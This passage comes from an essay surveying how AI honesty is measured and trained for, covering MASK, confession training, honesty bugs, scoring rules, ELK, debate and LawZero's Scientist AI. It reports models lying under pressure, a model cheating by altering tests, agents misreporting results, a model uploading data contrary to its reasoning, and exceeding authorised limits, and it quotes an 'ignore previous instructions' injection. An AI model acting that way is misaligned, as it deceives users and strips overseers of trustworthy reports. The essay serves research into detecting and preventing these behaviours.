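A sceptic could reply that consistency alone shows little. The library's copying program gives the same answer every time, and few people would say that it believes its records. Related questions are a harder test, but a language model might answer those consistently too because it plays the same character each time. The neutral questions in MASK begin with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", so they reveal what the model says in that role. If it misleads people in that role as well, the test will record a misleading answer as its belief. (Researchers call the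 general problem of getting at what a model knows "eliciting latent knowledge".)

Asking models about themselves may not help much either. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, for example whether they would lie under pressure. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. But the models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" on the same items predicted each model's behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models seem to have been describing AI systems in general rather than themselves.

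*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes a more favourable view of models' self-knowledge, citing experiments that link their self-reports to their internal states. Both findings can be right, because predicting one's own conduct is a different task from reporting a current state. A model could also be bad at predicting whether it will lie and still have stable beliefs about the world, such as where the Eiffel Tower is.

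### How MASK works

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, of which Ren and colleagues keep 500 private so that they can tell if developers have tuned their models to the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

The test begins with a human-written pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to say something false without ordering it to lie. For example, the prompt might cast the model as a press officer for a politician who claims to have ended poverty, then have a journalist ask about the poverty rate.

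The testers also ask the model about the poverty rate three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, or the model responds that it doesn't know, they record that it has no belief.

A second language model then reads the responses and extracts the position each one takes, such as "above 5%" or "not above 5%". Vague remarks such as "some people say" don't count as positions. Ordinary code compares the results. The tested model lied if what it said under pressure differs from its belief, and its belief is inaccurate if it differs from the truth. A model that believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. If the model takes no position under pressure, the testers record an evasion.

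Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition of lying, but their code doesn't check for it. They rely instead on their choice of scenarios, leaving out obvious fiction and silly examples and writing prompts in which a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody. They also left out lies of omission, so a model could pass MASK with the remark about the café.

The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated judge's verdicts in 86.4% of them. Because the two disagreed on about one example in seven, a difference of a few percentage points between two models may come from the judge.

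### MASK results from 2025 and 2026

Ren and colleagues tested leading models in early 2025 and found that Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, the rate rose to 63% for GPT-4o and 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (a correlation of −0.60). The honesty score is the share of examples in which a model didn't lie, so evasive answers and examples where the model has no consistent belief also raise it. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of examples and so scored 86.9%, compared with 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it gave explicitly honest answers in only 13.9% of examples. In the other 73%, it was evasive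 or had no consistent belief.

A reader raised this problem in the comments on the researchers' forum post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, and preferred a score that compares honest answers only with lies. On that score, Llama 3.2 1B gets 13.9/(13.9 + 13.1), or about 51%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets 64%. The researchers replied that their appendix has a similar measure, which leaves out cases where the model has no belief, but keeps evasions. That measure still correlates negatively with computing power, but more weakly. In the post, they said they were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not confident that it gets worse.

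Some newer models do much better. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of figures Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. Other developers' results vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for Code World Model. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5 scored high and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 48. Testers don't all use the same examples, judge or scoring method, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

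Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports an exception to the upward trend, with a lower MASK score than for the company's other models since Mythos Preview. The model was more willing to follow system prompts telling it to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it identified these claims as false but rated the text "low-harm" and wrote it. This is better evidence of a gap between belief and statement than MASK usually provides, because the model wrote that the claims were false just before it answered.

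### Honesty in a model's activations

Researchers can look for honesty in a model's activations, much as Heidari and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested. They compare the activations for the same text when the model is instructed to be honest and when it is instructed to be dishonest, then use the difference to score new answers or change the model's behavior.

Ren and colleagues used such differences to train two Llama 2 models to be more honest. This training, which changed the models' internal representations, raised the share of examples without a lie by 6.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 13.1 for the larger. Adding a request for honesty to the prompt raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points respectively, so the request worked better than the training for the smaller model.

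*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports larger gains. Three methods of steering the activations of Llama-3.3-70B raised its MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Part of this increase may come from evasive answers. Ren and colleagues found that the same model avoided lying in 55.1% of examples but was explicitly honest in only 24.7%. The starting score of 53.6% is close to 55.1%, which suggests that the score counts evasive answers as honest.

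The experiments show that changing activations can reduce lying on MASK, but detecting lies is harder. A detector built from the two instructions is trained to distinguish a model told to lie from one told to be honest. It might miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to, or flag fiction as lying. To check for these errors, a tester would need examples of real lies, and to label them she would have to know what the model believed. Using activations therefore doesn't avoid the problem of identifying beliefs.

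### Training models to confess

Another approach is to train models to admit what they have done. *Split Personality Training* describes 2025 work in which Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each main answer. They rewarded the confession for honesty, separately from the task reward.

Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by altering the tests that its code has to pass. If the model lost its reward for the task by confessing honestly, training would favour denial. If the confession is rewarded separately, the model keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. The confession reward is meant to expose cheating and does not directly discourage it. The trained models had a low rate of false negatives, cases where a model misbehaves and doesn't confess.

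A low false-negative rate isn't enough, because a model that confesses after every answer has no false negatives. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured false confessions in ordinary models without OpenAI's training. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of these confessions may have been accurate, since an ordinary model can invent citations without being trained to.

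False confessions matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and confesses to 95 of those, but confesses falsely after 20% of the other 9,900. Its supervisors will receive 95 true confessions and 1,980 false ones, so fewer than one in twenty confessions will be true.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested a related method, training models to admit factual mistakes in simple questions and answers. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives in very different tests. But in those tests the system prompt told the models to keep the objective secret, so a model that confessed was also disobeying an instruction. The researchers acknowledge that the training may have weakened obedience as well as strengthened honesty. The method also can't reveal an objective that the model can't put into words.

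*Split Personality Training* puts the confessing persona in a small set of extra weights, which the developers switch off while the main model answers. Training the persona therefore can't change how the main model behaves. This is a guarantee by construction, which OpenAI's method lacks because it trains the same weights the model uses for ordinary tasks. The guarantee covers only the main model, so the developers still have to test whether the persona tells the truth.

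Ren and colleagues used confessions to check MASK. After GPT-4o answered a pressure prompt, they asked it whether its answer was true, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as lies or honest answers. This gives the verdicts some support, but GPT-4o could see its earlier answer and may only have checked the facts in it, which another model could have done without any information about GPT-4o's beliefs.

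### Whether these tests measure honesty

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Language-model benchmarks in general have problems with construct validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that weaknesses in how they define, test and score their subject often undermine the conclusions people draw from them.

Developers had been using tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty, so a model could seem to become more honest just by learning more facts. MASK was designed to avoid this by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. But a high MASK score could also mean that the system prompt has little effect on the model, since many of the scenarios use that prompt to apply pressure by assigning the model a role.

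In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than other recent Claude models, but an automated audit found it "somewhat more honest" than earlier ones. For the audit, other AI models ran about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, looking for unprompted deception, important omissions and false claims to have finished a task, among other things. Both results may be accurate, since Mythos 5.1 may be more likely to say false things when a system prompt calls for them and less likely to mislead people otherwise. The audit is probably more relevant to a company that wants an agent to report on its own work, and MASK to a company worried about what its customers could make the model say.

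Researchers can also check whether a test predicts behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game of social deception. Models with lower honesty scores tended to win more, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant, and two Gemini models accounted for most of it. The game also isn't an ideal check, because winning takes skill and an impostor who lies is following the rules.

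Tests of honesty also face the problem that a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual.

### Honesty bugs

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that software engineers treat dishonest reports as defects to find, fix and test for again. It defines an honesty bug as a case where a system required to communicate faithfully makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgement at the time.

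Let F(x) be 1 if the situation x requires faithful communication and 0 if it doesn't. Let S(j, p) be 1 if the model's judgement j affirms a proposition p, and 0 if it denies p. S(y, p) is the same for the output y. There is an honesty bug if

F(x) = 1 and S(j, p) ≠ S(y, p) for some proposition p.

The comparison applies only when both the judgement and the output take a definite position on p.

Suppose an agent has to run some software tests and report whether they all passed. One test fails, and the log records the failure. The agent writes in its reasoning that a test failed, then reports that all the tests passed. This is an honesty bug, provided that the written reasoning reflects the model's judgement. Engineers who have only the log and the report can tell that the report is false, but not whether the agent lied or misread the log, so Xiao and colleagues would call the result "inconclusive".

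The definition excludes several cases that resemble dishonesty. A model playing a werewolf in the party game Werewolf may claim to be a villager, because the game permits deception and F(x) is 0. A model that cites a nonexistent book it believes is real is mistaken but not dishonest. Nor is a model dishonest if its belief changes before it answers.

The condition about faithful communication helps with Mythos 5.1. If a novelist wants a speech for a character who thinks the moon landing was faked, F(x) is 0. If a student asks what happened in 1969, F(x) is presumably 1. A tester who applies the definition must decide which kind of situation each prompt describes, whereas in MASK the people who chose the scenarios make that decision.

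The definition also leaves out omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence. Xiao and colleagues exclude these to keep the boundary clear, but as a result the remark about the café doesn't count as an honesty bug, and the library assistant doesn't have one if it shows the diet book's sales and hides the withdrawal notice. Kazeev and Phan's definition could cover both cases, but it would be harder to apply. A tester would have to decide which omissions are strategic, whereas Xiao and colleagues only ask her to compare two positions on the same proposition.

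The proposal depends heavily on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Some companies show users only a summary of this reasoning, which Xiao and colleagues don't accept as direct evidence. Even the original can be incomplete or wrong. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Cohere in which a Qwen model tried to upload data to an outside address, although its reasoning described answering without using any tools. If developers train a model against bugs found this way, it may also learn to write less revealing reasoning. The number of detected bugs would then fall without any improvement in honesty. Xiao and colleagues therefore want testers to publish the number of inconclusive cases along with the bugs. They haven't yet tried the method on real systems.

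### A release that OpenAI shelved

Tests like these can affect what developers release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In the tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, and press accounts also said it had shown more deception.

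Despite its lower MASK score, Mythos 5.1 was released that month. Anthropic gave it to vetted customers and released the same model with more safeguards to the public. The two decisions may be consistent. Mythos 5.1 lost points for writing falsehoods that a system prompt had asked for, many of them well-known conspiracy theories. An agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did is more dangerous, because the people who could stop it rely on its reports.

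## Training objectives for which the honest answer scores best

A test can find dishonesty only after a model has learned it. Developers would prefer to reward honesty from the start of training, and for some training objectives they can prove that the honest answer scores best. People who call a system "honest by design" usually have such a proof in mind.

### Scoring a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Her employer can't read her mind, but he can compare her forecast with the weather. Under the Brier score, her loss is the square of the difference between her report r and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If her belief is p, she expects a loss of

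p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

If she reports 0.7, this is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The same formula, rearranged, shows that every other report is worse than 0.7:

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

She can't do anything about p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is zero only when she reports her belief.

Some scores that look reasonable don't make the honest answer score best. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, and the outcome counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If her loss were the absolute difference between her forecast and the outcome, instead of the square of that difference, she would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain of rain.

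Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the honest report has the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper, but a forecaster loses nothing by lying. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that developers train large language models on the logarithmic score. But those models predict text, so an honest probability for the next word reflects what people tend to write, which includes falsehoods.

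A developer who cites such a theorem could be claiming that the honest report gets the best score, that it is the only report to do so, or that training will produce a system that reports honestly. Mathematicians can often prove the first claim and sometimes the second. Whether training reaches the honest optimum, or something that behaves the same way, depends on what happens to an actual network, and so far people have had to find out empirically.

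### When a forecast changes the outcome

The forecaster can't make it rain, but some forecasts affect what they are about. Researchers call these *performative*. Suppose a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system reports r, the chance of a run becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.7r.

An honest forecast must be right after people have read it, so r = 0.2 + 0.7r, which gives r = 2/3. The expected loss is again q(1 − q) + (r − q)², but the system can now influence both terms.

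| Report r | Chance of a run q | q(1 − q) | Error (r − q)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The system gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This is slightly wrong, since the true chance after the announcement is 90%, but it makes the outcome much easier to predict and the bank much more likely to fail. Even announcing that a run is impossible scores better than the honest forecast.

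Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. This second result excludes forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

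A situation can also have several honest forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if the system made them. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same Brier loss, so neither honesty nor the score gives the system a reason to prefer the one under which the bank will probably survive.

People do respond to predictions in this way. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what an AI system had predicted. The system's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as people changed their choices. The effect was modest and the task artificial, but nobody had trained the system to influence people.

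One remedy is a different scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the error as small as she likes. But the stakes then vary so much that a human expert might earn millions for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

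*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) takes another approach, which amounts to scoring only the error column of the table, where the honest forecast gets zero and no forecast can score better. Nobody observes q directly, so the scorer has to estimate the error. If the same forecast applies to two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, then (r − y₁)(r − y₂) has an expected value of (r − q)². A hospital with many similar patients might be able to use this method, but a newspaper making a forecast about one bank can't, because it sees only one outcome.

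### Forecasts for each possible decision

When a forecast affects the outcome, there may be no honest forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, because it is the closest the system can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

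The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. If the forecasts affect patients only through the hospital's decision, both can be correct at once. Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this result. But the system can still gain by lying. If it honestly reports 20% with care and 90% without, the hospital provides the care and the system's expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it claims that care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds care, so that false forecast is never tested, and the expected loss on the accurate forecast of 90% is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

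Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and scores each by how much better it does than the other. For each option, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast. If both forecasters claim that care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds care and both score zero. This shared lie is unstable, because if one forecaster switches to the honest 20%, the hospital provides care and the honest forecaster wins by 0.75², or about 0.56. If both are honest, neither can gain by steering the hospital towards an easier patient, because its rival's score would improve by the same amount.

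Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium here, meaning that neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, and that in every equilibrium the hospital makes the best choice. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve this whatever the hospital's preferences are. But honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Both forecasters could falsely say the risk without care is 99%, and the error wouldn't lower their scores because the hospital provides care anyway. Hudson shows that complete honesty becomes the only equilibrium if the hospital picks an option the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. But with even the slightest noise in the forecasts, that rule picks options at random.

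The proofs also assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. The options have to be detailed enough too. If a diner asks only which restaurant she would enjoy, for example, the system is still free to influence what she orders there.

It may be simpler to reward the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitable proper score to such a reward can make correct forecasts optimal. The hospital would then have to specify how much it values every outcome, which is fairly easy for survival but much harder for most of what people might ask a general-purpose AI system.

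### Answers that nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, a subsystem occasionally hides the oracle's answer from its users. Developers would score the oracle only on those occasions, when the answer can't have affected the outcome, so the usual theorem about proper scoring rules applies again.

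If the chance of a bank run is 20% when the newspaper publishes no forecast, the oracle's answer will be 20%. Once the newspaper prints this, the chance rises to 34%. The answer is honest, but it describes a situation that the readers aren't in. That makes it a poor guide for someone with money in the bank, though it may be what people want from a warning, since disaster forecasts are usually meant to help prevent the disaster.

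Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting how much information an answer can carry. This makes elaborate manipulation harder, though an oracle limited to "yes" or "no" could still start a bank run by saying "yes".

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes) describes gaps in the counterfactual design. If the oracle hides an answer that people need, they will probably ask again in other words, and the second answer can affect the outcome on which developers score the first. If two companies each have a counterfactual oracle, each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. The only stable pairs of answers may then be self-fulfilling.

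### What training on past data leaves open

In practice, developers would probably train an oracle mostly on records of past events, which its forecasts couldn't have affected. An oracle that ignores the effects of its forecasts and one that would exploit them can therefore have the same training loss, so the training data don't determine which one developers get. Rubi and Johannes call the oracle that ignores its effects "consequence-blind". They think such an oracle would be ideal for safety, but that one blind to every kind of influence is unlikely to arise by default.

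Ordinary training can lead to an honest forecast even when, as in this example, another forecast would score better. Suppose the newspaper starts with a forecast of 0.5, sees runs at 55% of similar banks, and retrains the system to match. The next forecast is 0.55, which produces runs at 58.5% of banks, and further rounds move the forecast towards the honest value of 2/3. Each round treats the outcomes as fixed and moves the forecast closer to them, so training never pushes the system to forecast a run with certainty, although that would score better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions.

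Other procedures could reach the dishonest optimum. Suppose a company deploys ten systems in ten similar towns and keeps the one with the best record. A system that always announces that a run is certain has an expected loss of 0.10, while an honest one has 0.22, so the company will probably keep the system that causes the most runs. Hudson lists such selection as one way performative behaviour could arise. A network might also learn during training to search for high-scoring forecasts and keep doing so once its forecasts affect people. Bengio and colleagues address both problems in the Scientist AI by forbidding selection for downstream effects and having a separate component choose among self-fulfilling forecasts using audited criteria.

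Hudson tested some of this with small networks that advised a simulated decision-maker on eight possible actions. He deliberately let the forecasts' influence on the decision affect training. Networks trained in the usual way became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose but less accurate overall, and their advice stopped improving early. Networks trained with zero-sum scores kept improving, and this training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. The results are encouraging about training itself, but the task was tiny and its true probabilities came from a random network.

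### Reporting what the model knows

Everything so far assumes that someone eventually sees the true outcome. Often nobody does, and then a dishonest system can get a perfect score without influencing anything.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and can predict what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the system has to represent the theft and the picture internally. The developers therefore add a "reporter", a part of the network that reads these representations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

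Developers train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence, hoping it will become what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which puts the system's knowledge into words. But it might become a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would give. If a thief has stolen the diamond and fooled the camera, and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still there, a direct translator answers "no" and a human simulator answers "yes".

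If every training label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training and have the same loss, so honesty is one of at least two optimal strategies. Honesty isn't optimal if some labels are wrong. For example, if people label 1,000 training cases and get ten of them wrong, the human simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

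The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, then offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One popular idea starts from two situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator must answer the same way in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could get this reward by using the system's internal numbers as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video.

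A subtler proposal uses a series of thefts in which the thief puts up the picture faster and faster. At some point it goes up between two frames of the video, and the human simulator's answer jumps from "no" to "yes" although hardly anything has changed. Developers could penalise such jumps. This fails if the system stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

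The Alignment Research Center described a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. Each counterexample is a network that training could conceivably produce, though nobody has shown that it would. These counterexamples count heavily against a guarantee, which has to cover every network the method might produce, but a developer who only wants a method that usually works could still test the proposals.

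### Debate

Debate is a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, each looking for flaws in the other's argument, until the dispute comes down to a claim simple enough for a human to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that honesty wins in a mathematical version of this game, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Beth Barnes later pointed out that with realistic limits, a dishonest debater can produce an argument so complicated that an equally capable opponent can't find the flaw.

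Researchers have since tried to prove more realistic theorems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the honest debater's computing power but covers fewer problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers more problems, but guarantees only that an honest "estimator", the debater that checks the other's argument, wins on average. The newest result, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), holds for each question separately.

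The protocol has two debaters, Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice makes a claim that is true if most of the 99 published papers on a topic are sound and support it. She says 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones. He picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false statement. Alice then has to break that statement down in the same way, and after a fixed number of rounds a human judges whatever is left.

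If Alice had said that only 50 papers support her claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob would have a one in 50 chance of finding that mistake. Under the protocol, Alice loses if she uses such a fragile argument. To measure fragility, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, which is 66/17, or about 4, for the argument with 66 papers and 50 for the argument with 50 papers. If the errors are enough to overturn the conclusion and Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to its weight, he finds an error with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

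After d rounds, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is one in 64, so he would need about 190 repetitions to catch a false claim with 95% probability. Checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol in which people only give verdicts can do much better than their ρ^d.

If Alice is right and has a sturdy argument, she always wins, while a wrong answer always carries some risk of losing. Honesty is therefore her best strategy whatever Bob does, and if Bob follows the protocol, no other answer does as well as the correct one. "Honest" here means correct, so a debater with a sincere but false belief can lose. The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Alice must be able to answer all the sub-questions, a sturdy argument must exist, and the human must judge the final claims correctly.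 A mathematical proof with 99 steps, all of them necessary, has a sensitivity of 99, so an honest Alice who relied on it would lose. And if people share a mistaken belief about some simple matter, a debater can win by appealing to it, much as the human simulator scores well by copying labelling errors.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the extra reward for honesty can be small. In the example with three rounds, a lying Alice might win as many as 63 of every 64 single debates. Honest debaters win all 64, so honesty is optimal, but a training process might not detect such a slight difference.

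Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports the finding in its title and summarises earlier work. In that work, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text when they could see only part of it. When only the debaters could read the text, people did better with debate than with a single adviser. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker language model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

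*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) gives a more optimistic view of weak judges than the October paper. The disagreement matters because training takes far more judgements than people can provide, so developers will probably use AI judges for most of them. One proposal is to use a panel of different judges, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. A panel would help less if its members shared weaknesses, and the debaters would still be trained to win its approval.

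## The safety argument for the Scientist AI predictor

The Scientist AI is a proposed system whose training never depends on how anyone reacts to its answers. In contrast, developers train ordinary chatbots partly on the approval of the people who rate them, and debaters score by persuading a judge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first proposed the system. Yoshua Bengio then launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop it, and he and colleagues published the formal argument for its safety in the summer of 2026.

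LawZero traces deception and resistance to shutdown to *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A model may pick this up by imitating people, who have goals, or by being rewarded for answers that people like. LawZero proposes separating prediction from action. A neural network called the predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, and ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05, its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. A language model's probabilities are instead about which words are likely to come next.

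### Facts and claims

LawZero wants to train the predictor on text that has gone through a process called *contextualization*, which turns each piece of text into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proven statements and outputs of programs that someone has run become factual observations. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward." This record is true even though the claim is false. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement that someone said hello.

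Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet full of pages claiming that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim. The predictor would learn more about the people who write such pages, without necessarily agreeing with them. Contextualization may also help against prompt injection, because the predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker could target contextualization itself.

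The Scientist AI proposal specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't supply an algorithm for it. Some cases look difficult. For example, a blood-pressure reading in a medical journal is a measurement, but everyone except the researchers knows about it only through their report. If contextualization labels the reading as a fact, the predictor will accept the number even if it was fabricated. Contextualization is therefore supposed to treat most sources as communication acts, which is safer but leaves the predictor fewer facts to learn from.

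### The probabilities the predictor aims for

The predictor still has to judge whether a claim is true, and its target is the Bayesian posterior. Take the author of a diet book who claims that the diet protects the heart. Before reading the book, we might give this a probability of 0.5. The author would probably make the claim if it were true (0.9), but might well make it anyway to sell books (0.6). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the diet works is now

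0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

Then a trial measures no benefit. If this result had a probability of 0.1 with a diet that works and 0.8 with one that doesn't, the probability falls to

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16.

Bengio and colleagues write P₀ for the prior, the probabilities before any data, and Dₙ for a dataset of n records. The posterior probability of a statement y in a context x is then

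Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The predictor's prior covers a vast collection of causal models, programs that describe how some things cause others, and gives shorter programs more weight. Causal models matter here because sources copy each other. If ten authors independently made the claim about the diet, each as unreliable as the first, their agreement would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.98, but if nine of them copied it from the tenth, the probability should stay near 0.6.

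Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly over so many models, so developers would train the predictor, Q, on a loss that is zero only when all its answers match Pₙ.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers should depend on the prior, the kinds of models it considers and the data, and never on the effects of giving those answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor or the computer is too slow. This matches the ordinary meaning of "honest" in clear cases, such as the library's cataloguer who typed a wrong date in good faith.

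The fit is worse when a system holds something back. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to avoid confident answers that the posterior doesn't support, a property they call epistemic caution. They acknowledge that a network could meet this standard even if its hidden layers contained a conclusion it didn't report. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* includes the line "It may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie." But claiming to be unsure can itself be a lie, as when a guard who knows that a diamond is gone answers "I'm not sure" when asked about it.

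The definition also covers only the predictor, so the software around it could still mislead readers by choosing which accurate answers to show.

### The Explainer and the meaning of "true"

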